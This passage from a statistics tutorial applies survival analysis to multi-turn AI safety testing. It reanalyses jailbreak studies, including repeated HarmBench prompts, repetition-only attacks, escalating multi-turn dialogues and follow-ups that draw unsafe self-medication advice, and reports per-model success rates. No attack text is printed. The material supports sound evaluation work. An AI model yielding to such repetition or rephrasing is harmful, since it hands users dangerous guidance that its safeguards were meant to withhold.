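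This works only if departures are unrelated to the risk of failure. Without that assumption, the transcripts show only that between 28 and 55 of these 100 conversations would have failed by turn 4. The lower figure assumes that none of the 27 that dropped out would have failed, and the higher figure assumes that all of them would have. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) note in *Survival Analysis Part I* that the bias is likely to be small when few people drop out, but here more than a quarter of the conversations did.

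Medical life tables often use intervals of a year or more, and analysts then commonly subtract half of the dropouts from the number at risk, as if they had left midway through the interval. The same correction here would raise the estimate to 33.5%, but it is appropriate for a table of turns only if users leave before the reply arrives.

### Why the last turns are the least certain

The standard error of the estimate usually comes from Greenwood's formula, which *Actuarial Analysis of Survival after Breast Cancer Diagnosis among Lithuanian Females* gives in this form:

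standard error of Ŝ(t) ≈ Ŝ(t) × √(sum of dₖ / [nₖ(nₖ − dₖ)] for k = 1 to t)

The four terms under the root, calculated from the table, are 0.0011, 0.0009, 0.0016 and 0.0022. They give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval for the four-turn risk of 22.1% to 42.4%. That interval contains both shortcut estimates, so with 100 conversations chance matters more than the choice of method. With 10,000 conversations in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about one percentage point on either side of 32.2%, and both shortcut estimates would fall well outside it.

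Turn 4 has the fewest violations but contributes the largest term, 38% of the sum, because only 50 conversations are left. Each violation has a larger effect on the survival estimate as fewer conversations remain. If ten conversations reached a fifth turn, one violation there would lower the estimate from 67.8% to 61.0%, whereas adding or removing one violation at turn 1 changes it by less than a percentage point.

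A flat end to the curve is just as unreliable. If five conversations are left and the true hazard is 10%, there is a 59% chance of seeing no violation at the next turn. The curve then stays level, which can be mistaken for safety. The confidence interval from Greenwood's formula doesn't widen either, because a turn without violations adds zero to the sum.

Clark and colleagues therefore suggest ending the plot before the end of follow-up. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests, as a rule of thumb, cutting the axis where fewer than five patients remain at risk in any group. Five is very few when the hazard is a few per cent, so a study of rare violations should probably end its curve much earlier.

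### Comparing two curves with the log-rank test

The log-rank test is the usual way to check whether two survival curves differ by more than chance. At each turn, the analyst pools the conversations at risk from both models. If the models had the same hazard, the violations at that turn would tend to split in proportion to the numbers at risk. This gives an expected number of violations for each model, and the analyst adds up the observed and expected numbers over all turns. The test statistic is

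(observed − expected)² / variance

for either one of the two models. A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05.

The test is most sensitive when one model's hazard is a constant multiple of the other's, and it can miss large differences in hazard that change direction. For example, the two models from the first section both fail in 40% of eight-turn conversations, one always at turn 1 and the other at a steady rate. With 100 conversations each, the first has 40 violations at turn 1 and none later, while the second has about 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 at turns 1 through 8.

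At turn 1 the first model has 40 violations and the second has 6, so the expected number for each is 23. Over the next seven turns the first model has none, and its expected number is 14.7. Its excess of 17 at turn 1 nearly cancels its later shortfall, so its totals are 40 observed and 37.7 expected, the statistic is 0.31 and p is 0.58. The p-value alone therefore gives no evidence of a difference between the models, despite the large difference at turn 1.

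The same cancellation happens when survival curves cross. In the simulations of *Beyond Bonferroni*, the log-rank test was the most powerful option when hazards were proportional but lost power drastically when the curves crossed, while four tests designed for changing hazard ratios kept high power. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 medical survival studies, which found that curves crossed in 47% of them and that 70% of those still used the log-rank test. Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote *Which test for crossing survival curves?* to help researchers choose an alternative. Researchers have to choose the test before seeing the data, because trying several and keeping the smallest p-value raises the false-positive rate.

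Clark and colleagues point out that the log-rank test does not measure how large the difference between two survival curves is. With enough transcripts, it will give a small p-value even when the hazards are 1.0% and 1.1%.

### Restricted mean survival time

A difference in turns is easier to interpret. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose comparing the area under each survival curve up to a fixed time. For data in turns the area is a sum, which *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) writes, for a horizon of u turns, as

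S(0) + S(1) + … + S(u − 1)

where S(0) = 1. The sum equals the average turn of the first violation if every conversation that gets past turn u counts as u. For the life table above it is 1 + 0.900 + 0.836 + 0.753 = 3.49 turns out of a possible 4.

Over eight turns, the model that fails only on opening messages has a restricted mean of 5.2 turns, and the steady one has 6.5. The log-rank test did not detect this 1.3-turn difference. But the result depends on the horizon. If both hazards continued unchanged to turn 30, the first model would have a restricted mean of 18.4 turns and the second 13.8, so the ranking would reverse. A tester who chooses the horizon after seeing the curves can often choose which model ranks higher.

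The measure also assigns the same value, u, to a conversation that fails at the last turn and one that never fails. *Helpful to a Fault* uses a variant without this problem. It measures time as the number of attack strategies tried, up to ten per request, and sums the cumulative risks after each strategy. A request that succeeds with the first strategy contributes 10, one that succeeds only with the tenth contributes 1, and one that never succeeds contributes 0. Higher values mean the model is less resistant to attack.

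The restricted mean also depends on exactly where the sum ends. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps in episodes of 20, with 82.4% of agents never abandoning their commitment. If each of those agents counted as 20 steps, they alone would contribute 16.48, which exceeds the reported mean even before adding the roughly 11% who gave in after the first step. The numbers fit if the steps run from 0 to 19 and the area under the survival curve is measured only up to 19. This is probably what happened, since the paper numbers its steps that way.

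### Topol's repeated prompts

Topol's experiment, published in the proceedings of the TrustNLP 2026 workshop, is a good example because the published numbers are detailed enough to check. He tested Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, all small enough to run on a laptop. He took 20 prompts from HarmBench in each of three categories: misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. He repeated each prompt verbatim to each model until the model produced a jailbreak or ten tries had failed.

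The judge sorted replies into five levels, and the top two counted as jailbreaks. A reply reached the second-highest level if the model refused the final goal but gave usable steps towards it, and the highest if the model complied. Replies that gave only general background on the topic did not count as jailbreaks.

| Model | Prompts that succeeded, of 60 | Survival at try 5 | Survival at try 10 | Reported median |
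|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

Each prompt stayed in the test until it succeeded or reached its tenth try. Because no prompt was censored early, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at each try is the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded, and survival at try 10 is one minus the attack success rate. The curve also shows when prompts succeeded. Against Phi-3, 26 prompts succeeded in the first five tries, but only 5 of the remaining 34 did in the next five.

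In the log-rank tests over all prompts, Phi-3 differed clearly from Llama (statistic 24.9) and Qwen (31.2), with p < 0.0001 for both. Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly (0.49, p = 0.48). Topol also ran nine tests within categories. Phi-3 did worse than the other two models on misinformation, where 16 of its 20 prompts succeeded. No pair differed significantly on illegal activities. On general harm, Qwen did better than Phi-3 (p = 0.0003) and, according to the paper, better than Llama (p = 0.037).

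That last result is weak because it compares no successes in 20 prompts with four in 20, and the log-rank p-value is an approximation that needs more events. Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives p = 0.11. Even the reported 0.037 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests, which requires p below 0.0056. Phi-3 is still clearly weak overall, at least for these prompts and this judge.

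The judge's 17.1% disagreement with human labels combines false alarms and misses. Llama and Qwen together produced more than 1,100 replies, and the judge flagged ten, so it wrongly flagged less than 1% of them. All ten events could still be false alarms. The judge could also have missed many more jailbreaks than that, and the results put no upper limit on how many.

### Did each try start afresh?

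Whether the tries were independent depends on whether the model could see its earlier refusals. Topol's protocol opens a fresh conversation "for each model and prompt", then sends the prompt, judges the reply and repeats. It does not specify whether each repetition starts a new conversation. Elsewhere Topol describes the work as being about single-turn attacks, which suggests that each repetition does.

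Topol built the experiment on PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source library for testing models by attacking them. After a failed attempt, PyRIT's prompt-sending component starts a new conversation for the next one, according to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.single_turn.prompt_sending*. If Topol used this component, every attempt began with a fresh context. That is likely but unconfirmed, because the paper does not name the component.

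Whether the tries share a context affects how to interpret the curves. Topol finds that Phi-3's hazard spikes in tries 1 to 6, suggests that its guardrails weaken in that window, and proposes resetting the context there as a defence. If each try already starts with a fresh context, earlier tries can't weaken the guardrails and a reset would change nothing. The hazard can still fall in that case, because the prompts that succeed easily drop out first.

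### When a survival median exists

The survival median is the first turn or try at which the survival curve falls to 50% or below. Llama's curve never falls below 90%, so ten tries are not enough to find its median. The reported value of 2 can only describe the six prompts that succeeded.

The category results confirm this. Only one of Llama's 20 prompts on illegal activities succeeded, so the reported median of 3 must be the try at which it worked. Qwen's overall median of 6 also fits. One of its four successes came at try 4, and the other three, all on misinformation, had a median of 8. If the earliest of those three came at or before try 4, the middle two of the four successes are at tries 4 and 8, which gives a median of 6.

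According to a note to Topol's table, a dash marks rows in which more than half the prompts were censored. Nine of the twelve rows meet that condition, but eight of them have a number instead of a dash. Only Qwen on general harm has no number, because no prompt succeeded and there were no values to take a median of.

Phi-3's median survival is between try 6 and try 10, not 2, since its survival is 57% at try 5 and 48% at try 10. The error makes Phi-3 and Llama look equally quick to fail, although Phi-3 failed on five times as many prompts. A median among failures also depends on the length of the test. If Topol had allowed 100 tries, late successes would have raised it without any change in the models.

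When fewer than half the conversations fail, a report can give the median as "more than ten tries" or use an earlier point on the curve. For example, Llama's survival falls to 90% at try 7, when a sixth prompt succeeded. A report can also give the restricted mean, which can be calculated however few conversations fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports a median of 17 steps, but 82.4% of its agents never failed, so this cannot be a survival median. The original model in *SaFeR-Steer* has a median on some of the test sets, where its survival falls below 50% within the ten-turn limit.

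### What a report should contain

The survival plot should show the number of conversations at risk and the number of violations at every turn, listed under the curve. From these counts, a reader can recompute the Kaplan–Meier estimate and its confidence interval, and see where the curve depends on only a few conversations. The report should also state the horizon, the unit of time, and whether counting starts at 0 or 1.

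The report needs to include the number of conversations that stopped early at each turn, broken down by reason: the turn limit, the user's departure, a block by a filter, or a technical error. A reader who thinks departures were related to risk can then calculate bounds like the 28% and 55% above. The report also needs to include the judge's model and instructions, the threshold for a violation, and separate rates for false alarms and misses.

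Greenwood's formula and the log-rank test both treat conversations as independent, but many test sets contain several versions of the same request. *Helpful to a Fault* uses 176 prompts, four versions each of 44 harmful tasks. A model that complies with one version will often comply with the others. If outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.5, a number chosen for illustration, the 176 prompts provide about as much information as 70 independent ones, and a confidence interval that assumes independence should be about 58% wider.

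The remedy is to resample whole tasks. *TAF-MED* does this for its medical conversations by drawing 5,000 random samples of scenarios with replacement and recomputing the results for each sample. Each scenario includes all its turns and the conversations of all eight models. For a survival curve, an analyst would recompute the curve for each sample and use the middle 95% of the values at each turn as the interval. Because all the models have the same scenarios in each sample, the method also works for the difference between two models. The log-rank tests in Topol's study do not account for the three models facing the same 60 prompts, and this omission usually makes a real difference harder to detect.

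## Why the risk per turn rises or falls

A hazard can change over a conversation for three reasons. First, the earlier turns may affect the model. Once it has given part of an answer, it may be more willing to give the rest, or a run of refusals may make another refusal more likely. Second, the user's messages may change, since many attackers start with harmless questions and ask for the forbidden content later. Third, the mix of conversations may change even if the risk in each one stays the same. The requests that the model handles badly fail in the first few turns, so those that remain are mostly ones it handles well. Statisticians call lasting differences in risk between conversations frailty, a term from medicine, where the frailest patients tend to die first.

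Clearing the history lowers the risk only if the history was raising it. If the risk per turn falls because of frailty, meaning that the conversations most prone to failure fail early and drop out of the sample, a long conversation does not make the model safer.

### Easy cases fail first

Suppose half the requests in a test have a hazard of 30% at every turn and the other half have a hazard of 2%.

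| Turn | High-risk share of remaining conversations | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The pooled hazard can fall even when each conversation's hazard stays constant, because high-risk conversations tend to fail early and drop out of the pool. Suppose half of all conversations have a 30% chance of failing at each turn and the other half have a 2% chance. The pooled hazard at turn 1 is 16%. When turn 10 begins, only 4% of the high-risk conversations have not yet failed (0.7⁹), compared with 83% of the others (0.98⁹), so the pooled hazard is down to 3.3%.

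If each conversation has a constant hazard, the size of the fall from one turn to the next is

variance of the hazards among remaining conversations / (1 − pooled hazard)

At turn 1, each hazard is 14 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.14² = 0.0196. The average hazard therefore falls by 0.0196 / 0.84, or 2.3 percentage points, from 16% to 13.7%.

A variance cannot be negative, so frailty alone cannot make the pooled hazard rise. If it rises by more than chance and nobody has left early, at least some conversations must have become riskier. A falling pooled hazard is harder to interpret, because it can fall even while the risk in every conversation rises. If every hazard in the example grew by a tenth at each turn, the pooled hazard would still fall, from 16.0% to 15.0% and then 13.6%.

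The pooled figures are still correct as forecasts. A randomly chosen conversation that has reached turn 10 without a violation has a 3.3% chance of one at that turn. Assuming the hazard stays at its first-turn value of 16%, however, overestimates the cumulative risk by turn 10 as 82.5%, when the true figure in this example is 57.7%. A tester who expected 82.5% could wrongly conclude that conversation had made the model more careful.

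### Repeated tries of one prompt

When a tester sends the same prompt in a fresh context each time, with the same model and settings, earlier tries cannot affect later ones, so the prompt has the same chance of success on every try. If the pooled hazard falls over many prompts, the cause must be differences between the prompts, not adaptation by the model. Such differences probably explain the falling hazard in Topol's experiment.

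*MultiBreak* shows the same effect on a larger scale in repeated trials of scripted dialogues. Against DeepSeek-7B, the hazard falls from 26.6% on the first trial to an average of 17.8% per trial on the next four and 8.0% on the last five.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) mathematically analyzes repeated attempts at benchmark problems. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. The paper proves that this happens exactly when enough problems have a success rate close to zero. If the share of unsolved problems after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b), the pooled hazard at attempt k is roughly b/k. With b = 0.5, the hazard is about 5% at the tenth attempt and 0.5% at the hundredth.

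Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much repetition can achieve without any attack. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and collected 100 answers to each unchanged request. In their main benchmark, with one answer per request, no unchanged request had succeeded against this model. After 100 answers, the result depended heavily on the judge:

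| How success was judged | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

The 100% figure is of little use because the phrase check also passes incoherent text. The 50% figure is more credible because the informal reading largely matched it. Under the same Qwen3 judge, none of the paper's eight jailbreak methods exceeded 30% on this model, although each used far fewer than 100 final answers.

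The 50% success rate after 100 answers could arise whether or not the requests differed in risk. A 0.7% chance of success per answer for every request would produce it, and so would a 5% chance for half the requests and none for the rest. Both are compatible with no successes in 50 first answers. After 14 answers, however, about 9% of requests would have succeeded in the first case and 26% in the second. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success against the number of repetitions, but for this experiment they give only the total after 100.

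### Comparing hazards late in a conversation

Frailty also distorts comparisons between two versions of a system. Suppose a new safety instruction halves the hazard of every request in the earlier example, from 30% to 15% and from 2% to 1%.

| Turn | Hazard without the instruction | Hazard with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 8.0% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 5.9% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.16 |
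| 20 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.85 |

The instruction halves the risk in every conversation, but at turn 10 it appears to do harm. With the instruction, more of the high-risk conversations have reached that turn without a failure, so they make up 20% of those remaining, compared with 4.6% without it.

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this argument about hazard ratios in 2010, using a trial of hormone therapy. The treated women's hazard was 1.81 times that of the placebo group in the first year but only about 0.70 times after six years. The treatment might have become protective, but the same pattern could arise if it harmed susceptible women early and left a hardier group behind. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that the women who remain years later are comparable.

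*Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) tested how large this bias can get. In the simulations, the bias was large only if an unmeasured factor multiplied the hazard by 15 or more, which Abrahamowicz and colleagues consider almost unheard of in epidemiology. When fewer than 15% of participants had the event, even a factor that multiplied the hazard by ten never biased the yearly estimates by more than 18%. They also note that the confidence interval for the 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14, so the late reversal could have been chance.

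This reassurance does not carry over well to conversations, because a small group of them may carry most of the risk. The hazards of the two kinds of request in the example differ by a factor of 15, and those of attackers and ordinary users probably differ by much more. Suppose 1% of conversations are attacks with a hazard of 30% per turn, and the rest have a hazard of 0.01%. Only about 1% of conversations then contain a violation by turn 10, yet the pooled hazard falls from 0.31% at turn 1 to 0.02% at turn 10. A safeguard that halved every hazard would make the risk at turn 10 appear 80% higher.

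Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, defend a limited causal reading of the hazard ratio. In a randomized trial, the ratio shows how the failure rate among survivors at a given time would change if the whole population received the treatment, but it does not generally show the effect on any individual. They suggest that comparing survival probabilities at a fixed time, or restricted means, may be better. In the example, the cumulative risk by turn 10 is 57.7% without the instruction and 44.9% with it, so this comparison correctly shows a benefit.

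### Unsafe medical advice in three turns

*TAF-MED* gives a real case in which the hazard rises and then falls. Eight models each went through the same 500 scenarios, for 4,000 conversations in all. In the first message, the user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat themselves and asks for guidance on medication. Two fixed follow-up messages rephrase the request, for example as an educational or hypothetical question. A GPT-4o judge labelled a reply unsafe if it gave usable guidance, leaky if it disclosed relevant drug information but not usable guidance, and safe otherwise.

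At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. The first reply was unsafe in 1,054 conversations and safe in 2,915. Of the conversations with a safe first reply, 53.7% (1,565) failed at the second turn. Of the 1,350 that remained, 16.6% (224) failed at the third. The hazards by model below are calculated from the published counts, and those for turns 2 and 3 leave out the 31 conversations that began with a leaky reply.

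| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | At risk at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 21.5% | 3.7% | 328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 34.8% | 6.3% | 272 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 43.7% | 8.5% | 224 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 167 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 63.3% | 20.8% | 120 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 66.0% | 46.8% | 126 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 67.1% | 37.5% | 72 |
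| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 88.9% | 65.9% | 41 |
| All | 26.4% | 53.7% | 16.6% | 1,350 |

Frailty cannot explain the rise at turn 2, which appears in all eight models. The change of message is a likely cause. Follow-ups that asked about pharmacies or obtaining the medicine led to an unsafe second reply in 21.5% of cases, compared with 79.9% for follow-ups that drew a social comparison. Follow-up types were not randomly assigned to scenarios, so differences between the illnesses may explain some of that gap.

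The changing mix of models explains about a quarter of the fall in hazard at turn 3. Grok and the two Claude models account for 42% of the conversations at risk at turn 2 and 61% at turn 3. If the mix had stayed the same as at turn 2, the hazard at turn 3 would be 25.1% instead of 16.6%, which is still less than half the hazard at turn 2.

Because the conversations continued after a failure, the share of unsafe replies can be measured across all 2,915 at each turn. It fell from 53.7% at turn 2 to 43.3% at turn 3. Losing easy cases cannot explain this fall, so either the third message was less effective or the history made the models more careful. At turn 3, 66.3% of the conversations that had failed at turn 2 produced another unsafe reply, compared with 16.6% of the others. The scenarios in the conversations that had failed may have been easier to get advice on, or the models may have continued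 in the direction they had already taken, and the data fit both explanations.

When the first reply was safe, the hazard at turn 3 was 36.0% after a leaky second reply and 12.0% after a safe one. The hazard was higher after a leaky reply in all eight models, so the mix of models does not explain the difference. A partial disclosure may make a full one more likely, or it may only be a sign that the model handles that scenario badly.

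Models also sometimes gave a safe reply after an unsafe one. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 (19.6%) had a safe third reply. The rate was 52% for Grok and 9% for Gemini.

### Agents that have to wait

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* tracks the hazard over 20 steps. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At every step, the agent either claims a reward of 1, which ends the run, or waits for a reward of 2 at the end. This tests commitment rather than compliance with a safety policy, and taking the smaller reward harms nobody. The results show how the hazard can change over many steps, but the rates do not apply to policy violations.

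Bogdanov and his co-authors ran the task 84,540 times with eight models and report that 17.6% of agents claimed early. Their count of 14,025 early claims gives 16.6%, so the higher figure is probably an unweighted average over the 512 combinations of model and condition. About 6.2% claimed at the first opportunity, which accounts for roughly a third of all failures.

The paper describes three hazard shapes. The hazard is low and nearly flat for GPT-4o mini, spikes in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaks early then rises again in steps 14 to 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. The grouping is somewhat loose, since the paper puts Qwen3-235B with the flat models in one place and with the early-spike models in another.

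Assigned personas had a large effect. Some agents were told to act as a child, an adult or a senior, and some to crave the marshmallow. Compared with the adult persona, the odds of claiming the marshmallow at a given step were 8.65 times as high for the child and 5.60 times as high for the senior. If an adult agent had a hazard of 1%, a child agent's would be about 8%. The odds were about a quarter as high for agents with no stated attitude to marshmallows as for those told to crave them.

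The experiment therefore mixes high-risk and low-risk runs by design, as in the frailty example. Without the personas, the early spike largely disappeared. Much of the fall in risk after the first step is probably due to high-risk personas leaving, not to agents becoming more patient.

The hazard rises late in Llama and Devstral. Frailty alone cannot raise a hazard, and no run ended early except through a claim, so some agents must have become more likely to make one. The growing history may be the cause, but so may the prompt, which states how many minutes have passed. To separate the two effects, a tester could tell a fresh agent that 15 minutes have passed and compare it with an agent that has waited through 15 steps.

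The agents' stated reasons also change over time. Impulse or craving accounts for 42.6% of early claims and 16.0% of late ones, while fatigue rises to 19.7% of late claims. The paper attributes the shift to learned patterns of human language and to the structure of the task, so the rise in fatigue claims does not show that agents get tired. Selection probably contributes as well, since agents with the child persona, who mostly cite impulse, tend to leave early.

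Another of the study's measurements shows selection directly. Some agents could see how many of their peers had already claimed. This number can only grow for any one agent, but the average among agents still waiting sometimes falls, because agents who have seen many peers claim are more likely to claim and leave.

### Designs that separate the explanations

The most direct control is a second arm in which each request gets as many replies as the attack does, each in a fresh context, so a ten-turn attack is compared with ten separate tries. Zhang and colleagues warn that a multi-turn attack may do better only because it has a larger search budget, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unmodified requests the same response budget as the attack. The two arms should be compared on cumulative risk, because comparing their hazards at turn 10 would run into Hernán's problem.

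The right control depends on what the tester wants to measure. Repeating the original request shows whether the dialogue does better than asking again. To measure the effect of the history, the tester has to send the later messages on their own. A message such as "and the dose?" makes no sense without the earlier messages, so the tester must first rewrite it to stand alone.

Without a control arm, one can sometimes calculate a ceiling. If the average chance of a violation in a single reply is p, the average risk after K fresh tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^K. Differences between requests can only make it lower. Varshney and colleagues report single-message violation rates alongside an adaptive attack that used up to 35 replies per rule, so the ceiling can be set beside their results:

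| Model | Single message | After 2–4 permitted requests | Ceiling for 35 fresh tries | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 29.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 75.2% | 76.8% |

For GPT-4o and the other models in the first four rows, repeating the single messages could not produce the adaptive attack's success rate, so the changed messages, the history or both must have contributed. For the two Llama models, the ceiling is too high to rule out repetition as the main cause, and only a control arm could show whether it was.

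The column for permitted requests shows the effect of the history more directly. A short, harmless history did not raise the violation rate for five of the six models, but it doubled the rate for Llama 3.1 8B. This is fairly good evidence that a few extra turns alone do not make most of these models more likely to commit a violation. It does not cover histories of dozens of turns or histories in which the model has already committed one.

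*MultiBreak* finds that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single messages grows with the number of turns. But it groups requests by the number of turns they needed for a successful jailbreak, and requests that needed six turns may be harder to break with one message. That alone would widen the gap, so the finding doesn't establish that long histories weaken models.

Randomizing the order of the messages separates the effect of their content from that of their position. If a message is equally risky at turns 2 and 8, its position has no effect. The comparison should include conversations that have already failed, because otherwise only the safer ones reach turn 8. Shuffling is impossible for attacks in which each message builds on the last reply. A tester can instead keep the final request fixed and randomly vary the number of harmless turns before it, or write the earlier replies in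 advance. *TAF-MED* lets each model continue from its own first reply, but notes that a fixed safe reply would better isolate the effect of the follow-up.

To measure frailty, a tester has to run each request more than once. In the example with hazards of 30% and 2%, a request that fails at turn 1 in one run has a 28.3% chance of failing at turn 1 in the next. If all requests were equally risky, the chance would be 16%.

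A random-effects model extends this idea to all turns. It gives each request i its own constant uᵢ, drawn from a distribution with mean zero:

log[hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))] = αₜ + uᵢ

αₜ describes how the hazard changes over turns for a typical request, and the spread of the uᵢ measures how much requests differ. With only one run per request, the two effects are very hard to tell apart. A test in which every request's hazard falls from 16% to 13.7% produces the same survival curve over those two turns as the mixture of 30% and 2%, so the estimates of the two effects would depend mostly on the distribution the analyst assumed for uᵢ.

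## Regression models for the hazard

A survival curve describes one group of conversations, and the log-rank test compares a few groups. Researchers use regression models with the hazard as the outcome to study several features at once, such as the user's language, message length and model version.

### One row per conversation and turn

The simplest of these models is an ordinary logistic regression on a rearranged table. Each conversation gets one row for every turn at which it is at risk, with a 1 if the first violation happened at that turn and a 0 otherwise. A conversation that fails at turn 3 becomes three rows with the outcomes 0, 0, 1. If the user leaves after a third safe reply, the rows are 0, 0, 0. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, a tutorial for medical researchers, call this a person-period data set. The model is

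log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx

Here αₜ is a separate constant for each turn, x is a feature (a covariate) and β is its effect. The constants let the risk rise and fall over the conversation in any pattern.

In this invented test of 200 conversations, half the users claim to be professionals in the field they ask about.

| Turn | Violations without the claim | Violations with the claim |
|---|---|---|
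| 1 | 10 of 100 (10.0%) | 25 of 100 (25.0%) |
| 2 | 5 of 80 (6.3%) | 10 of 60 (16.7%) |
| 3 | 3 of 75 (4.0%) | 5 of 45 (11.1%) |

These conversations produce 460 rows. At turn 1, the odds of a violation are 10 to 90 without the claim and 25 to 75 with it, so the claim multiplies the odds by 3. The numbers are chosen so that the ratio is also 3 at the other two turns. The regression therefore estimates an odds ratio of exactly 3 (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 5.44), which corresponds to β = log 3 ≈ 1.10.

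Several rows from one conversation do not need a correction for repeated measurements, because the regression multiplies their probabilities, and the product is the probability of the conversation's outcome. For example, the probability of failing at turn 3 is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3), with one factor for each of the three rows.

To turn the coefficient into a cumulative risk, the analyst calculates each group's hazard at each turn and multiplies the survival probabilities. Without the claim, survival after three turns is 0.900 × 0.9375 × 0.960 = 0.81, so the risk is 19.0%. With the claim, it is 44.4%. An odds ratio of 3 here multiplies the cumulative risk by 2.3. The same odds ratio applied to a hazard of 0.1% per turn would raise the risk over a hundred turns from 9.5% to 25.9%. A report that gives only the odds ratio omits the cumulative risk, which an operator most needs to know.

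*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses this model for agents that have to wait for a reward, with a separate constant for each of the 20 steps. Some agents had to question themselves with a tool before each decision, while for others this was optional. Requiring it multiplied the odds of claiming the reward early by 1.10 (p < 0.001). This effect is statistically significant but small. If the hazard were a constant 1% per step, the requirement would raise the risk over 20 steps from 18.2% to 19.8%. A difference this small is easy to detect with 84,540 runs.

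### The Cox model

The Cox model multiplies the hazard instead of the odds:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard when x is zero. The factor exp(β) is the hazard ratio, written θ below. Cox's method estimates θ without estimating the baseline.

Suppose five conversations are in progress, two with the professional claim and three without it, and exactly one of them fails. The two have a hazard of θh₀ each and the three have a hazard of h₀ each. Given that one failed, the probability that it was a particular conversation with the claim is

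θh₀ / (2θh₀ + 3h₀) = θ / (2θ + 3)

The baseline has cancelled out. In general, the probability that the failure belongs to conversation i is exp(βxᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(βxⱼ) over all conversations j still at risk. The partial likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all failures, and the estimate of β is the value that makes it largest. If a conversation with the claim fails first and one without it fails next, the product is

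θ / (2θ + 3) × 1 / (θ + 3)

which is largest at θ = 2.12. Two failures are of course far too few for a useful estimate.

The calculation uses only the order of the failures. Suresh and colleagues point out that predicting anyone's survival therefore takes a second step, estimating the baseline hazard. If time is continuous and θ is constant, the survival curve for x = 1 is the baseline curve raised to the power θ. A hazard ratio of 2 therefore raises a baseline risk of 10% to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and a baseline risk of 50% to 75%.

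### Covariates that change, strata and clusters

Covariates can change from turn to turn. In the row-per-turn table, each row holds the current values, and the Cox model compares the values of a conversation that fails at a given turn with those of the other conversations at that turn. Li and colleagues use message length and measures of how far the topic has moved as covariates of this kind.

A covariate's value has to be known before the reply it is meant to predict. Total conversation length breaks this rule. If testers stop at the first violation, a conversation that fails at turn 2 is always short, and length will look protective even if it has no effect.

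Some requests are much easier to get through than others. A stratified Cox model accounts for this by giving each request its own baseline hazard and comparing conversations only within the same request. This removes the request's difficulty from the comparison, even if that difficulty changes over time. But a request provides no information about the effect of a feature that is the same in all its conversations, and the model cannot estimate the effect of the request itself.

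Clustered standard errors leave the estimate unchanged and adjust its uncertainty for related conversations. Li and colleagues cluster by conversation, but all nine of their models answered questions from the same set of 700. If some questions make every model likely to change its answer, clustering by question would be better, and the confidence intervals would probably be wider for features of the question, such as its difficulty.

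### Many failures at the same turn

The partial likelihood above assumes that conversations fail one at a time. When time is measured in whole turns, many fail at the same turn. In the invented test, 35 conversations fail at turn 1, with no order among them.

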